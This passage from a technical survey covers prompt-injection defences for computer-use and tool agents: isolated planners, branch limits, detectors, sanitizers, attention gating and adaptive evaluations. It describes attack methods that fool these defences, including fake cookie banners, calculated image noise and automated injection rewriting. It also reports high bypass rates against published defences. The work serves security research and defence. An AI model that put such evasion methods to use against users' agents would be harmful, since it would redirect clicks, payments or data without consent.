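| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that do not run on a given attempt, but they are still worth writing. On 60 tasks with three attempts at each, the system completed 35 with the full method and 11 with basic instructions. However, the full method is less secure, because an attacker who can mislead the quarantined models has about 24 branches to target instead of two.

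Foerster and colleagues' version of FIDES lets the planner read yes/no answers about the screen, because otherwise the planner could not react to anything. A planner that can ask unlimited questions could eventually reconstruct the screen, so they capped each task at 15 screen actions and 70 function calls, and each stored value at five uses.

### The OSWorld results

OSWorld has 369 tasks in real programs, including a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. It counts 30 of them as successes by default because they cannot be checked automatically, which leaves 339 tasks with automatic checks.

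Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. To get this figure, they ran each undefended agent once, with at most 15 steps per task, then gave the defended agent up to five attempts at the tasks the undefended agent had solved.

| Tasks | Undefended, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
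| Solved by undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 of 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |
| Solved by undefended OpenCUA-32B | 76 of 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Solved by undefended UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 of 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| All 339 tasks, with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | Not tested |

OpenCUA and UI-TARS are open models trained to operate screens. In each row, the model in the first column also served as the quarantined vision model.

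The single-attempt figures probably exaggerate the loss in the first three rows. An undefended agent would fail some of the tasks it had already solved if it ran them again, and these sets leave out any task that only the defended agent could solve. The last row avoids both problems, and there UI-TARS lost 9 of its 60 successes with the defence.

Foerster and colleagues also report a relative improvement of up to 19% for small open models, from 24.4% to 29.0% of all 369 tasks. This compares three defended attempts with one undefended attempt, and both percentages include the 30 automatic successes.

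A five-attempt score assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked, and Foerster and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Retrying is reasonable for changing a font but riskier for sending an email, because a failed attempt may already have sent the wrong message.

The undefended agents were also weak by current standards, partly because of the 15-step limit. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official rankings, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how much isolation would lower the scores of the best current agents.

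The choice of planner mattered more than the choice of vision model. On UI-TARS's 60 tasks, the five-attempt score ranged from 65.0% to 68.3% across the three vision models. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 completed 12, Grok-4 completed 10, and the others completed between 4 and 6. GPT-5 completed only 3 of the 17 on its first attempt and the other nine on later attempts, by writing different plans. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to write similar plans each time, so extra attempts helped them less.

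The token overheads of 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA and 29.6 times for the FIDES version come from these 17 tasks. API charges were about $0.32 per task for CaMeL-NOVA and $4.47 for the FIDES version, excluding the cost of running UI-TARS locally. The defended runs had up to five attempts at each task, and the undefended agent apparently had one, so part of the overhead comes from retrying.

### Branch steering

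An attacker who cannot add to the plan can still try to choose which path the program takes through it. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of data-flow attack branch steering. False content on the screen misleads a quarantined model, and the model's answer sends the program down a branch that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose but that is harmful in this situation.

In one test, an advert contained a fake cookie banner. The plan included a search for a cookie button, the vision model returned the location of the fake one, and the interpreter clicked it and opened the attacker's website. Cookie banners are a convenient target because nearly every browsing plan looks for one early. The search also covers whatever is on the screen, without checking which page the agent has reached. Counting the bits in the yes/no verdict on whether a banner is visible would not have revealed this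 danger, because the search for the banner's button can return any point on the screen.

In a second attack, Foerster and colleagues covered an advert in what looked like random noise. They had calculated the noise to make UI-TARS click on a particular drug instead of the natural products database, and it also made the model give a plausible reason for the choice. The demonstration used a single screenshot and required access to the model's internals, which an attacker would have if the agent used a public model.

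### Checking what the quarantined model reports

Foerster and colleagues tested two ways of catching false observations. In the page-structure check, another model uses the browser's own list of elements on the page to judge whether the proposed click matches the element the plan calls for. This can reveal that an apparent cookie button is inside an advertisement. In the second-model check, a model from a different developer reviews the screenshot and the vision model's answer, in the hope that one attack will not fool both models.

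| | Page-structure check | Second-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie banners flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms on harmless tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| False alarms on the browser tasks alone | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Tokens, compared with no defence | 5.0 times | 6.6 times |

The detection rates are not directly comparable, because each check was tested on a different kind of advert. The page-structure check was tested on ordinary image adverts, which a standard frame identifies as advertising. Foerster and colleagues tested the second-model check on adverts that can carry their own web code, which lets the fake banner replace that frame in the list of elements. The calculated noise also got past the second-model check, even at a setting that accepted many false alarms for the sake of security.

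Nearly all the false alarms came from real cookie banners that a check mistook for fakes, so making either check stricter would block more ordinary browsing. The rates are uncertain because each check faced only ten attacks, but neither check comes close to a guarantee.

The failed attacks suggest a simpler precaution, which is to have the planner always specify the type of element it is looking for. Some plans searched the page only for a specific type, such as buttons, and these searches did not return the fake banner because an ordinary image advert cannot contain a real button. Always specifying the type would leave attackers fewer elements to imitate, although an advert with its own code could still include a button.

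### What control-flow integrity still prevents

Branch steering is much less useful to an attacker than full control of the agent. Foerster and colleagues compare attackers' goals by what the plan must already contain and how many false answers the attacker needs.

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | False answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open the attacker's website | A search for something predictable, such as a cookie button | One |
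| Make the user's task fail | A search for any element | One |
| Redirect a payment | A payment step, which must run while the user is logged in | At least two that fit together |
| Steal data | A step that reads the data, then a step that sends it | At least two |
| Add a new action to the plan | Not applicable | Impossible |

If an agent's planner is separated from the screen, a fake banner cannot add a payment step to a request to browse a database. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that this separation alone stopped all 51 prompt injections from OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-use agents.

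The guarantee in the last row of the table is weaker for a screen agent than for an agent with ordinary tools. An email assistant's plan limits what the assistant can do because each tool has a known effect, but a screen agent's plan limits only when it can click or type. If the vision model returns a false location, a planned click on a cookie button could land on a "Delete" button on the same screen. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may cause such clicks, though they expect that an attacker who cannot imitate the element would need to calculate pixels that mislead the model.

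A user can also inspect a complete plan before it runs, and other defences can use it to set each step's permissions. It helps with privacy too, because a company can run the vision model on its own machines and never send a screenshot to the planner's developer.

### Limits on each branch

A click has no fixed meaning, so COBRA, a system by Zingrillo and colleagues, checks what the click causes. It builds on an idea from *ceLLMate* (2025), a system for restricting browser agents. Actions in a browser take effect through HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a website. Unlike a click, a request specifies the site it goes to and often shows which operation it will perform.

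COBRA's planner writes a branching plan before the agent sees the screen, then attaches limits to each branch. These limits restrict which sites the branch may contact and, where possible, which operations it may request and which values it may send. When the plan runs, ordinary code blocks any request that breaks the active branch's limits. A click on the fake cookie banner would fail because the attacker's website would not be on the branch's list of allowed sites.

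Zingrillo and colleagues tested this on STEER-Bench, a benchmark they built for branch steering, with tasks such as bank transfers and changes to a patient's dosage. Of its 199 attacks, 74 could be run against a standard agent. Of these 74, 94.4% succeeded against that agent and 89.5% against an agent with an isolated planner but no further limits. None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA, but 87.6% did when the researchers switched off the protection that each attack targeted. COBRA blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 harmless runs.

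The benchmark counts an attack as successful when a harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. Zero successful attacks is therefore good evidence that the enforcement works, but weaker evidence that a planner will always choose the right limits.

COBRA's protection also depends on whether it has a user-approved description of a website's operations. Without one, it can't distinguish between operations on the same site and can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA both ways on 19 attacks from WASP, another benchmark. In one, the user had asked the agent to comment on an issue in a software project, and the injection instructed it to add an access key to a project on the same site. All 14 attacks that stayed on the same site succeeded when COBRA had no descriptions, but it blocked all 19 attacks when it had them.

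Few websites publish such descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts them by exploring a site, and its drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks. Someone still has to review each draft and update it when the site changes.

Other actions never appear in an HTTP request that COBRA can check. A desktop email program may send messages by another route, and a word processor can overwrite a file on the user's own disk. Requests can also omit values that COBRA needs. If a shop's checkout request contains only an item number, COBRA has to get the price from the screen, where an advert or a review can display a false one. COBRA also cannot detect harmful wording in a permitted comment.

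Zingrillo and colleagues measured utility on 361 OSWorld tasks, this time with up to five attempts for both the defended and the undefended agents.

| Models | Undefended | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The gain in the first row comes with a much stronger planner, which the undefended UI-TARS lacked. The other rows better show how much performance is lost by planning without seeing the screen, because each uses the same model for the whole task in both columns. Sonnet 5 kept about three quarters of its successes, and Kimi K2.5 kept about three fifths.

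Repeated attempts still account for much of COBRA's score. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, it completed 78 of the 361 tasks on the first attempt and 133 within five attempts. Zingrillo and colleagues reduced the need for repeated attempts by having the planner write five plans and merge them into one longer program before the agent starts. With merged plans, COBRA completed 105 tasks on the first attempt, and the average cost per task rose from $0.33 to $0.59.

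## Gating what the model reads

An isolated planner is less capable because it cannot see the material it is working on. An input gate lets the planner read that material but is meant to reduce its influence. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes a detector in front of the model as the easiest defence to deploy, because neither the agent nor its model has to change.

### Classifiers and thresholds

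A detector is a classifier, usually much smaller than the agent's own model, that scores each tool result for how likely it is to contain an injection. Software blocks the result if the score passes a threshold. *RAISED* (2026) describes a typical arrangement using Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. The classifier checks each new tool result separately, and the software replaces the whole of any flagged result with a notice that data was omitted. If a mailbox search returns ten emails as one result and one of them triggers the classifier, the software removes all ten.

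A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Liu measured both effects for fifteen detectors. Replaying the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 tasks with no attacks present gave Liu 339 results that were certain to be harmless. At its default threshold, a detector called PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them, including a bank's confirmation that a password had been updated. Most tasks need several tool results, and losing any one can end the task, so PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Even a detector that wrongly flags only 1% of results will interrupt 18% of tasks that need 20 results, if its errors are independent.

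PIGuard still performed poorly with a higher threshold. When Liu set the threshold so that PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's injections. At the same false alarm rate, it caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, an older benchmark. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA, though none of the attacks in Liu's test. A detector may therefore score high on a benchmark only because it trained on similar text.

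Detectors also mistake harmless discussion of attacks for real attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that did very well on ordinary test data but blocked 31% of harmless prompts about security and related topics, taken from public collections. No threshold could fix this, because many of the harmless prompts scored as high as real attacks. The lowest false alarm rate they could reach on these prompts without spoiling detection was 22.6%. A simpler detector scored a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking at 0.85.

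A classifier's errors can also depend on the input's language. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that a ProtectAI classifier flagged nearly every Kurdish or Arabic input as malicious, while Prompt Guard 2 missed almost every attack in any language.

### Why most blocked messages can be harmless

Real attacks are rare, so even an accurate detector can block far more harmless messages than attacks. The share of blocked messages that really are attacks is

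πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all messages that are attacks, t is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags.

Suppose an assistant reads 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages will block 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages. Eleven out of every twelve blocked messages are harmless. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the same calculation for a hypothetical defence and varies the assumptions:

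| Attacks among 100,000 messages | False alarm rate | Attacks blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

The first two rows use the same detector and differ only in the number of attacks. This problem doesn't show up in standard test sets because they contain far more attacks than a real mailbox does. Shire and Kim calculated that the share of real attacks among their own detector's alarms would fall from 89.3% with nine harmless messages per attack to 7.0% with 999.

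A designer can reduce the waste by running the detector only where a mistake would be serious, such as before a payment. Attacks are likely to make up a larger share of what it checks there, and false alarms are easier to justify.

### A detector trained on tool results

The best detector in Liu's comparison was a 308-million-parameter classifier from Horizon-Labs, released in 2026. Its training data includes five public collections of injections planted in documents and tool results. Liu searched those collections for attacks from all the benchmarks in the study and found none, so the detector had not simply memorised the benchmark attacks.

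The table compares it with three others. The τ-bench benchmark simulates customer service agents, and Liu planted attacks in the names of products the agents looked up. The last three columns give the share of injections caught when the threshold allows 1% false alarms.

| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped by false alarms, default threshold | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
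| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Horizon-Labs' detector is a large improvement on earlier ones, but it still missed nearly one in five AgentDojo injections and most of those in BIPIA. Liu chose each detector's threshold using the same harmless text that was used in the test, which favours the detectors, and tested only fixed attacks. An attacker who knew which detector was in use would get more injections past it.

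Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a detector with about 0.5 billion parameters to read the user's question and the retrieved text together, so that it can judge an instruction in the text against the user's request. A larger model wrote and labelled the training examples, a second model labelled them again without access to the first labels, and Rai kept only the examples where the labels agreed. On new examples from the same source, the detector caught 99.4% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 2.6%.

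Rai also tested pairs in which the same sentence was harmless in one context and malicious in the other. "Delete all previous output", for example, belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news story. The detector classified both cases correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for ProtectAI's classifier, which saw only the retrieved text. But Rai's detector caught almost none of the attacks in PoisonedRAG, which plant fluent false statements instead of commands. An email that falsely reports a project as on time would also pass this gate because it contains no command.

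A detector reads the attacker's text, so the attacker can include instructions aimed at the detector. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for web agents to resist such instructions. The guard reads the user's request, a screenshot and the page's code. They first trained it on 177,585 examples, about half of them malicious, then on pages with instructions aimed at the guard. Finally, they had an attacking model repeatedly rewrite its injections to get past the guard, and trained the guard on those that succeeded. WARD caught nearly all the attacks in several benchmarks it had not trained on. However, in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) adapted attacks to each of a range of web-agent defences, including WARD. Those attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

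### Cleaning the text

A sanitizer removes the suspicious part of a tool result and passes on the rest, so an agent that fetches ten emails doesn't lose them all because of one bad sentence. The sanitizer in *SPILLWAY* (2026) uses fixed rules and no model. It deletes text that imitates a role heading, and it replaces forged chat turns, including the marker characters around them, with a placeholder. It also replaces passages that address the agent about its task and passages that claim a payee's bank account has changed.

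If the software removes every marker character from untrusted text, an attacker is guaranteed to be unable to insert a real boundary between messages. That guarantee is very narrow. Ye and colleagues found that a model may treat text as the user's simply because it sounds like a user, which no list of forbidden characters can prevent. The rule about bank accounts has a different weakness, since it would also remove a supplier's honest notice of a new account.

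Other sanitizers use models to decide what to remove. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) presents SONAR, which splits a document into sentences and scores whether each one follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards the trusted instruction. It removes the sentences that differ most from the rest or read like commands, along with suspicious neighbours. This depends on the injection standing out, so it suits a web page with one hostile comment better than an email written entirely by an attacker.

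The sanitizer in *CausalArmor* (2026) is a language model that reads the user's request and the tool result, then rewrites the result to keep only the relevant facts. It can handle wording that no fixed rule anticipates. But the sanitizer must read an injection to remove it, so the injection may steer the sanitizer too, and a false statement looks like one of the facts it should keep.

*SPILLWAY* combines its sanitizer with a separate check that blocks forbidden actions. Even when the check blocks a harmful action, a model that has followed an injection may neglect the user's task. The sanitizer is meant to keep the model working on that task.

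### A gate on each attention head

A gate can also work inside the model, where attention heads control how much each earlier token contributes to the next computation. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) let each head learn how much weight to give trusted and untrusted tokens. They reasoned that heads specialise. If some heads mainly carry instructions and others mainly carry facts, training can reduce the weight the first group gives to untrusted text while the second group still reads it.

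The application assigns each token to one of three channels based on its source. The trusted channel contains system messages, the user's request and the model's own output. The untrusted channel contains tool results, and the template channel contains the markers between messages. An attacker therefore cannot change a token's channel by imitating the user.

An attention head normally gives each earlier token j a score, sⱼ, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Heads of Security (HoS) multiplies each token's weight by a gate before working out the shares:

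aⱼ = σ(g) × exp(sⱼ) ÷ Z

- aⱼ is the share of the head's attention that goes to token j.
- g is a learned number that depends on the channel of token j and the channel of the token that is attending to it.
- σ(g) is the gate, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᵍ), which always lies between 0 and 1.
- Z is the sum of σ(g) × exp(s) over all the tokens, which makes the shares add up to 1.

Suppose an attention head gives the same score to the user's request and to an injected instruction, so each receives half of the head's attention. With a gate of 1 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the split becomes 91% to 9%. Because the gate for untrusted text is still above zero, an attacker could restore the even split in that head by finding wording that raises the injection's score by 2.3 (exp(2.3) is about 10).

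With three channels, each head has nine gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, so HoS trains 80 × 64 × 9 = 46,080 numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers of 64 heads and twelve gates per head, because its attention has an extra component that also needs gating, so HoS trains 18,432 numbers.

Shilov and colleagues compared HoS with two other defences, SecAlign and ASIDE. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that follows the user over the one that follows an injection. HoS learns from the same pairs but adjusts 46,080 parameters in Llama, compared with SecAlign's 349 million. ASIDE rotates the initial vector of every untrusted token by 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently when it comes from an untrusted source. It then retrains the whole model.

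### Results against SecAlign and ASIDE

The hardest test in which the attacker had no access to the model's internals used RL-Hammer, which trains a second language model to rewrite injections until they work on a chosen target. The table shows the strongest attacker's success rate against each version, and results on two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and the model was given five solved examples before each one.

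| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | HoS |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer attack success rate, GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| RL-Hammer attack success rate, Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy, GPT-OSS-20B | 68.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy, Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3% | 16.1% | 54.8% |
| AgentDojo utility, Llama-3.3-70B | 53.7% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| AgentDojo utility under attack, Llama-3.3-70B | 36.2% | 63.9% | 52.4% |
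| AgentDojo attack success rate, Llama-3.3-70B | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |

The RL-Hammer results are the best evidence for HoS. They also show how little a fixed test can reveal, since the fixed attacks from the same collection never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B, even without a defence. The 10% success rate may still be an underestimate. It came from an attacker trained against SecAlign, while the one trained against HoS reached only 3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that an attacker learns slowly when it rarely succeeds, so longer or better training might produce a stronger one.

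The evaluation also included attackers who could see the model's internals. An AI system spent 50 rounds improving an existing attack specifically against HoS on GPT-OSS-20B. The improved attack needed about three times as much computation to succeed half the time against HoS as against SecAlign or the undefended model. That is a useful increase, but an attacker with enough computation can still succeed.

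On ordinary questions without solved examples, all three defences performed about as well as the original models. When the prompt included examples, SecAlign often answered one of them instead of the final question, which explains its 16.1% on MMLU-Pro. ASIDE scored 52.1% on the same test with GPT-OSS-20B. Shilov and colleagues think that retraining so much of a model on a narrow set of single requests taught it habits specific to that format. They acknowledge that more varied training data might prevent this.

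On AgentDojo with Llama, HoS stopped slightly more attacks, but SecAlign completed more tasks. With GPT-OSS-20B, HoS gave the better combination of attacks stopped and tasks completed. ASIDE completed only 10% of tasks with GPT-OSS-20B because the model largely lost its ability to call tools. Shilov and colleagues also ran AgentDyn, another agent benchmark. There, HoS reduced Llama's utility without attacks from 33.7% to 18.3%, while SecAlign raised it to 41.7%.

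### Turning down all untrusted text

A designer who wants to weaken untrusted text might apply the same fixed gate to every head. Shilov and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-OSS-20B. The second column shows how much weight untrusted tokens kept relative to trusted ones.

| Gate | Relative weight of untrusted text | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every head, mild | 24% | 60.8% | 11.1% |
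| Same for every head, stronger | 9% | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| Same for every head, strongest | 4% | 22.6% | Below 0.4% |
| HoS | Different for each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

Bringing the uniform gate's attack success rate close to HoS's reduced utility by about nine percentage points. The uniform gate reduces attention to facts as much as to commands, so an agent can't read an email well enough to summarise it.

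HoS avoids much of this loss because its heads learn different gates. Most make the head attend less to untrusted text, but a minority make it attend more. In a test where the agent summarised emails and was supposed to report any injection, the undefended model reported 11.0% of them. With only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text switched on, it reported 28.2%, so those heads seem to help the model notice attacks. With all the gates on, it reported only 3.1%, so HoS makes a model less likely to warn the user about an injection as well as less likely to obey it.

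Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, build source labels into the model in a similar way. Their provenance-aware transformers sort tokens into four "rings", for the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier output, the user's words and outside content. The model adds a learned vector for each token's ring to that token's representation, multiplied by a learned scale so that later processing does not obscure it. It also adds a learned bias to the attention scores, which strongly reduces attention from the model's own output to outside content. Training first teaches the model what the rings mean, then how to resist injections. The paper reports attack success rates near zero on four datasets. The learned bias weakens attention without cutting it off, so the evidence for what the paper calls a structural boundary is still a set of tests.

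### The Defense Trilemma

Two theoretical papers from 2026 argue that perfect gates are impossible. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper, D, that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** every safe prompt passes through unchanged.
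- **Completeness:** every prompt is safe after rewriting.

Each prompt x has a risk score, f(x), that changes smoothly with x, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold, τ. The proof also assumes that the set of prompts is connected, meaning it forms a single piece.

In the simplest case, prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves every number below 0.5 unchanged, including 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. Because the wrapper is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, but 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the wrapper is not complete. The general proof applies the same reasoning to any connected space.

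This basic result guarantees only one failure, exactly on the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues need further assumptions to prove the more worrying result that a whole region of prompts remains unsafe. They assume that the wrapper can change similar prompts only by similar amounts and that risk rises steeply enough beyond the threshold.

A computer has checked the proofs, but real gates may not fit the assumptions. Text does not form a connected space, because tokens are discrete. A blocking classifier isn't continuous either, since a tiny change in the score can decide whether the model receives a whole email or only a notice. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such classifiers from the theorem, although their introduction gives input classifiers as an example of the wrappers they mean. Sanitizers also don't have to preserve every safe prompt, and one that rewrites all incoming text deliberately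 gives up that property.

The paper also proves a version for finite sets, which does not assume continuity. A complete wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Real gates do this, but it is hardly a drawback, because a blocking gate is meant to replace many different injections with one notice.

The theorem therefore rules out a smooth rewriting step that never alters harmless text, and very few defences match that description. Bhatt and colleagues list retraining, changes to the model's architecture, checks on outputs and human review as outside its scope.

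### Shared embeddings

The inseparability result from Pant and colleagues applies to a wider range of real systems. They ask that a model's control decisions, such as whether to call a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded, so that a request in plain English and the same request in a disguised encoding lead to the same decision. They argue that no mechanism inside an ordinary transformer can guarantee this, because the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, attention mixes both into the computation that chooses an action, and a finite set of training examples cannot cover an unlimited number of encodings.

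The result applies only if three conditions hold: trusted and untrusted text go through the same processing, nothing fixed in the architecture keeps them separate, and the model's own computation determines the control decision. The basic agent loop meets all three, but systems such as FIDES don't meet the third, because ordinary code authorises each tool call.

Gates inside the model are a harder case. In ASIDE and provenance-aware transformers, a token's initial vector depends on its source, so an observer could in principle identify every token's source from that vector without error. HoS leaves the vectors unchanged but receives the source directly from the application. The attacker cannot erase the source label in any of these designs.

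But a reliable label does not ensure that the model acts on it. Untrusted text still reaches the computation that chooses a tool, and nobody can test every way of wording an injection. This is a reason not to claim a guarantee against injection, but it does not prove that a successful attack exists. The theorem also does not give an attack success rate for any particular model.

Pant and colleagues exempt architectures with a hard mask, which completely prevents untrusted tokens from influencing control decisions. A model with such a mask would have control-flow integrity, but it would also have the same limits as an isolated planner.

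### When a lower rate is enough

In practice, a gate reduces how often untrusted text steers a model but doesn't limit what that text can do once it gets through. Even a very low success rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) conclude that if a model can produce any text, an output filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. For some rules about whether a statement is true, or what a program will do when it runs, no such algorithm exists. A filter for such a rule may still make few mistakes, and real outputs have a maximum length, which in principle removes the obstacle.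 Amer and colleagues recommend stating such a rule as a tolerated error rate for a particular use and attacker. Where a rule must hold exactly, they favour software that can observe and stop each action.

A gate is enough on its own when a successful attack does little irreversible harm. For example, it is enough for an assistant that sorts newsletters into folders, because the user can easily move a misfiled newsletter back. Gates also make sense for outputs that no fixed rule can protect, such as the wording of the manager's summary, provided the manager knows the summary could be wrong.

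An assistant that can pay invoices or send private files needs a firmer limit than a gate, because a single successful attack may be irreversible. The designer should first restrict the payees, amounts and recipients with ordinary code, because the gate will sometimes fail. The gate can still reduce the number of attacks that reach those restrictions and help the assistant finish the user's task.

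## Testing whether the bound holds

Somebody has to attack the finished system, because the case for a gate rests on measured attack success rates and a proof about a design assumes that the code matches the design. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that most published security results for defences outside the model, including CaMeL and FIDES, come from fixed benchmarks whose attacks are older than the defences.

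### Deriving tests from the bound

The bound for the email assistant makes a separate promise about each output, so each promise needs its own attack.

| Promise | Attack | Result that breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The plan stays search, summarise, send | An email asks for another action | Any other tool call runs |
| The manager's address comes from the directory | An email gives a new address for the manager | The message goes to that address |
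| The manager receives text only from emails the manager may read | An email about the project contains text the manager may not read | Any of that text appears in the message |
| One rewritten email among ten cannot change whether the summary reports a delay | The tester rewrites each email in turn | The report changes |
| Few attacks falsify the rest of the summary | Emails contain believable false statements | The summary repeats them more often than the stated rate |

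A single success disproves any of the first four promises, while the last can only be judged from many attempts.

Widely used agent benchmarks cover only some of the ways an injection can influence a model. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged 20 public collections of injections into one set of 444,498 distinct attacks and classified several thousand by method, such as faking the injection's source or giving the model a reason to comply. In a competition where attackers could adapt to the defences, the attackers favoured methods that the benchmarks rarely include.

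Once the tester has chosen the attacks, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run each attack without the defence. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended system is no evidence that the defence works.
2. Give the attacker the full design, including the policies, and let them revise the attack after seeing each result.
3. Attack the values in the plan as well as the actions. For the email assistant, this means trying to change the address and the summary without adding a tool call.
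4. Replace the model with a stand-in that always does what the attacker wants, as Zhou and colleagues did with ELBA, and check that the enforcement code still blocks every forbidden call.
5. Record utility, the number of approvals the system requests from the user, and the extra computation, as well as the attack success rate.

The attacker in the second step should target more than the model. In the protocol Narisetty and colleagues propose, the attacker also tries to get untrusted data labelled as trusted, trick users into approving harmful actions, and leak secrets through side channels.

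### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who knew the defence and had plenty of computing power. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Nasr and colleagues ran four kinds of attack, all of which repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes several texts, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the best to write the next set. The first kind used the target model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. The second trained a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success. In the third, a language model revised earlier attempts without further training. The fourth used people, more than 500 of whom competed online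 for $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to set trusted text apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
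| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Block text that a classifier flags | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Blocks text that a classifier flags | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 95% |

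RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other methods defend against prompt injection. The tests used different benchmarks and attacks, so the table does not rank the defences.

Against MELON, an automated search with no knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time. When the search had access to the paper and the code, it found injections that behaved harmlessly in MELON's second run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Meta SecAlign shows how misleading a fixed benchmark can be, because its reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's standard attacks was only 2%.

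Human attackers beat every challenge in the competition. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the automated search on a selected set of scenarios, where the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all. A defence that survives automated attacks may therefore still fail against a determined person. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited the scoring.

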